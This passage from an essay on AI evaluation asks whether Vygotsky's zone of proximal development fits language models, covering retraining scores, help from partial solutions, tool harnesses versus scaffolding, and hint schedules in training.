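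After the two training runs, the retrained models get the bare prompt, so 70% and 90% are unaided scores, like those on Budoff's retest. If Harding and Sharadin are right that retraining produces a different model, these scores are the actual levels of two new models, and the original still has a zone of 25 points. Crediting the original with more requires arguing that the training only uncovered abilities it already had. That argument is reasonable for 100 examples, given how few demonstrations it often took to recover abilities that researchers had hidden. It is weak for 100,000, unless most of the improvement came early in the run. The instructional reading easily explains the large run, but it can't be used to determine whether the small one created any new ability.

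Giving the model half a solution is a difficult case for both readings. Vygotsky let the examiner begin a solution and leave the child to finish it, so the model's 60% score should count under the assessment reading. But if the first half contains all the hard steps, we learn little about the model from the score.

When Lee and colleagues showed their small model only the correct solution, it got 88% of those prompts right from the start of training, and an AI judge classed 87% of its responses as copied. Afterwards it did worse without help than a model that had practised the hard questions with no solutions. When they showed it a correct and a wrong solution without labeling them, it began at 23%, copied 14% of the time and ended up better than with unaided practice. So a high score with help can be a bad sign for learning. The evidence on partial solutions is mixed. Lee and colleagues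 got no overall benefit from showing the opening of a solution, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues got good results in mathematics by adjusting how much of the solution the student saw.

Python does the same part of the work every time, and the model never comes to do that part itself. Subtracting 20% from 80% and calling the remaining 60 points the model's zone would therefore be misleading. The gain also depends on the model's own ability, since running programs wouldn't help a model that couldn't write suitable ones. Vygotsky's typist is a fair comparison, because the typewriter extends what she can produce without developing her thinking.

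### The resemblance to Vygotsky's ape

The assessment reading seems to suit models best when help only uncovers an ability they already had. But Vygotsky would have denied that there was a zone in such cases, just as he denied that the ape had one, because help did not extend what the ape could do. A model also gains no new ability when one demonstration recovers a hidden one, or when reinforcement learning makes it reliable at problems it used to solve once in 256 attempts.

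According to Vygotsky, the ape couldn't use guidance to get better at solving similar problems independently. A finished model with worked examples in its prompt can't do this either, although its two scores are 25 points apart and the ape's two levels were equal. A tester who looked only at that gap would say that the model has a zone.

Training can produce development in a model, although Vygotsky set a high standard for it. In one lecture, he accepts that a trainer can combine intellectual skills an ape already has, but he doesn't count this as development. By that standard, even the models that learned to combine two functions they already knew might not have developed.

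A child's maturing functions are also there before anyone helps, as a defender of the assessment reading could reply, but they are unfinished, and Vygotsky cared about them because they would go on to mature. An ability that researchers have locked behind a password is already finished. So the more confident an evaluator is that the help added nothing, the less the model resembles Vygotsky's child.

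### Scaffolding and harnesses

People who write about AI often use "scaffolding" for a model's harness, the code that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes or try again after an error. In education, the word means help that is gradually withdrawn, and *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025) warns that continuous help from AI may shrink a student's real zone of proximal development. Most harnesses are not scaffolding in the educational sense, because developers don't plan to remove them or expect the model to manage without them later.

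Zhang, Hu and colleagues distinguish work on harnesses, which changes how a model behaves in use, from work on scaffolds, which changes how it learns. They also record whether each training method removes its help before the final test. Some methods leave part of the advice in the prompt, so their scores partly reflect that advice.

A score with the harness describes the model and harness together, so someone who downloads only the model may not be able to reproduce it. A score without the harness describes the model alone. Both scores are valid, but a company that sells the model inside its harness should care mostly about the combined score, as long as it names the harness among the permitted interventions. Developers could turn a harness into scaffolding by training the model on its successful runs and then removing the tools. Training a model to work without them would have little point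 for many tools, since a program does long division with little computation and no mistakes.

### Doing without Vygotsky

The best argument for borrowing neither reading is that the definition doesn't need one. An evaluator can list the permitted help, look for the best score and check it on new problems without knowing Vygotsky's work. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* asks whether training makes accessible behaviour more likely or gives a model behaviour it could not reach before. This is the useful part of the dispute between the readings, and the paper addresses it without a theory of child development.

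Borrowing the term also has drawbacks. Readers who know it will expect the model to soon do alone what it now does with help, but a model that has finished training won't. They may also take "outside the zone" to mean that the model can't do a task even with help, when a better prompt might have been enough. And because some researchers use the term for an intermediate success rate, two papers on a model's zone may report different quantities.

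Evaluators of models would still benefit from reading about dynamic assessment. Testers of children spent decades dealing with assistance that gives away the answer, hints that give unequal amounts of help, and scripts that suit one learner but confuse another. Model evaluators now face all of these problems, and they can use that experience without claiming that a model has a zone of proximal development.

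The case for borrowing is stronger in training, where ideas from teaching have led to methods that work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues took two rules from scaffolding, which were to wait before helping and to start with the vaguest hint. Breaking either rule lowered the average score. It fell from 50.9% to 48.4% when they gave the most explicit kind of hint straight away, and it fell further when they gave hints from the beginning of training. But these are rules about how to tutor, and a developer can follow them without accepting Vygotsky's claim that higher functions begin between people, which the experiments did not test.
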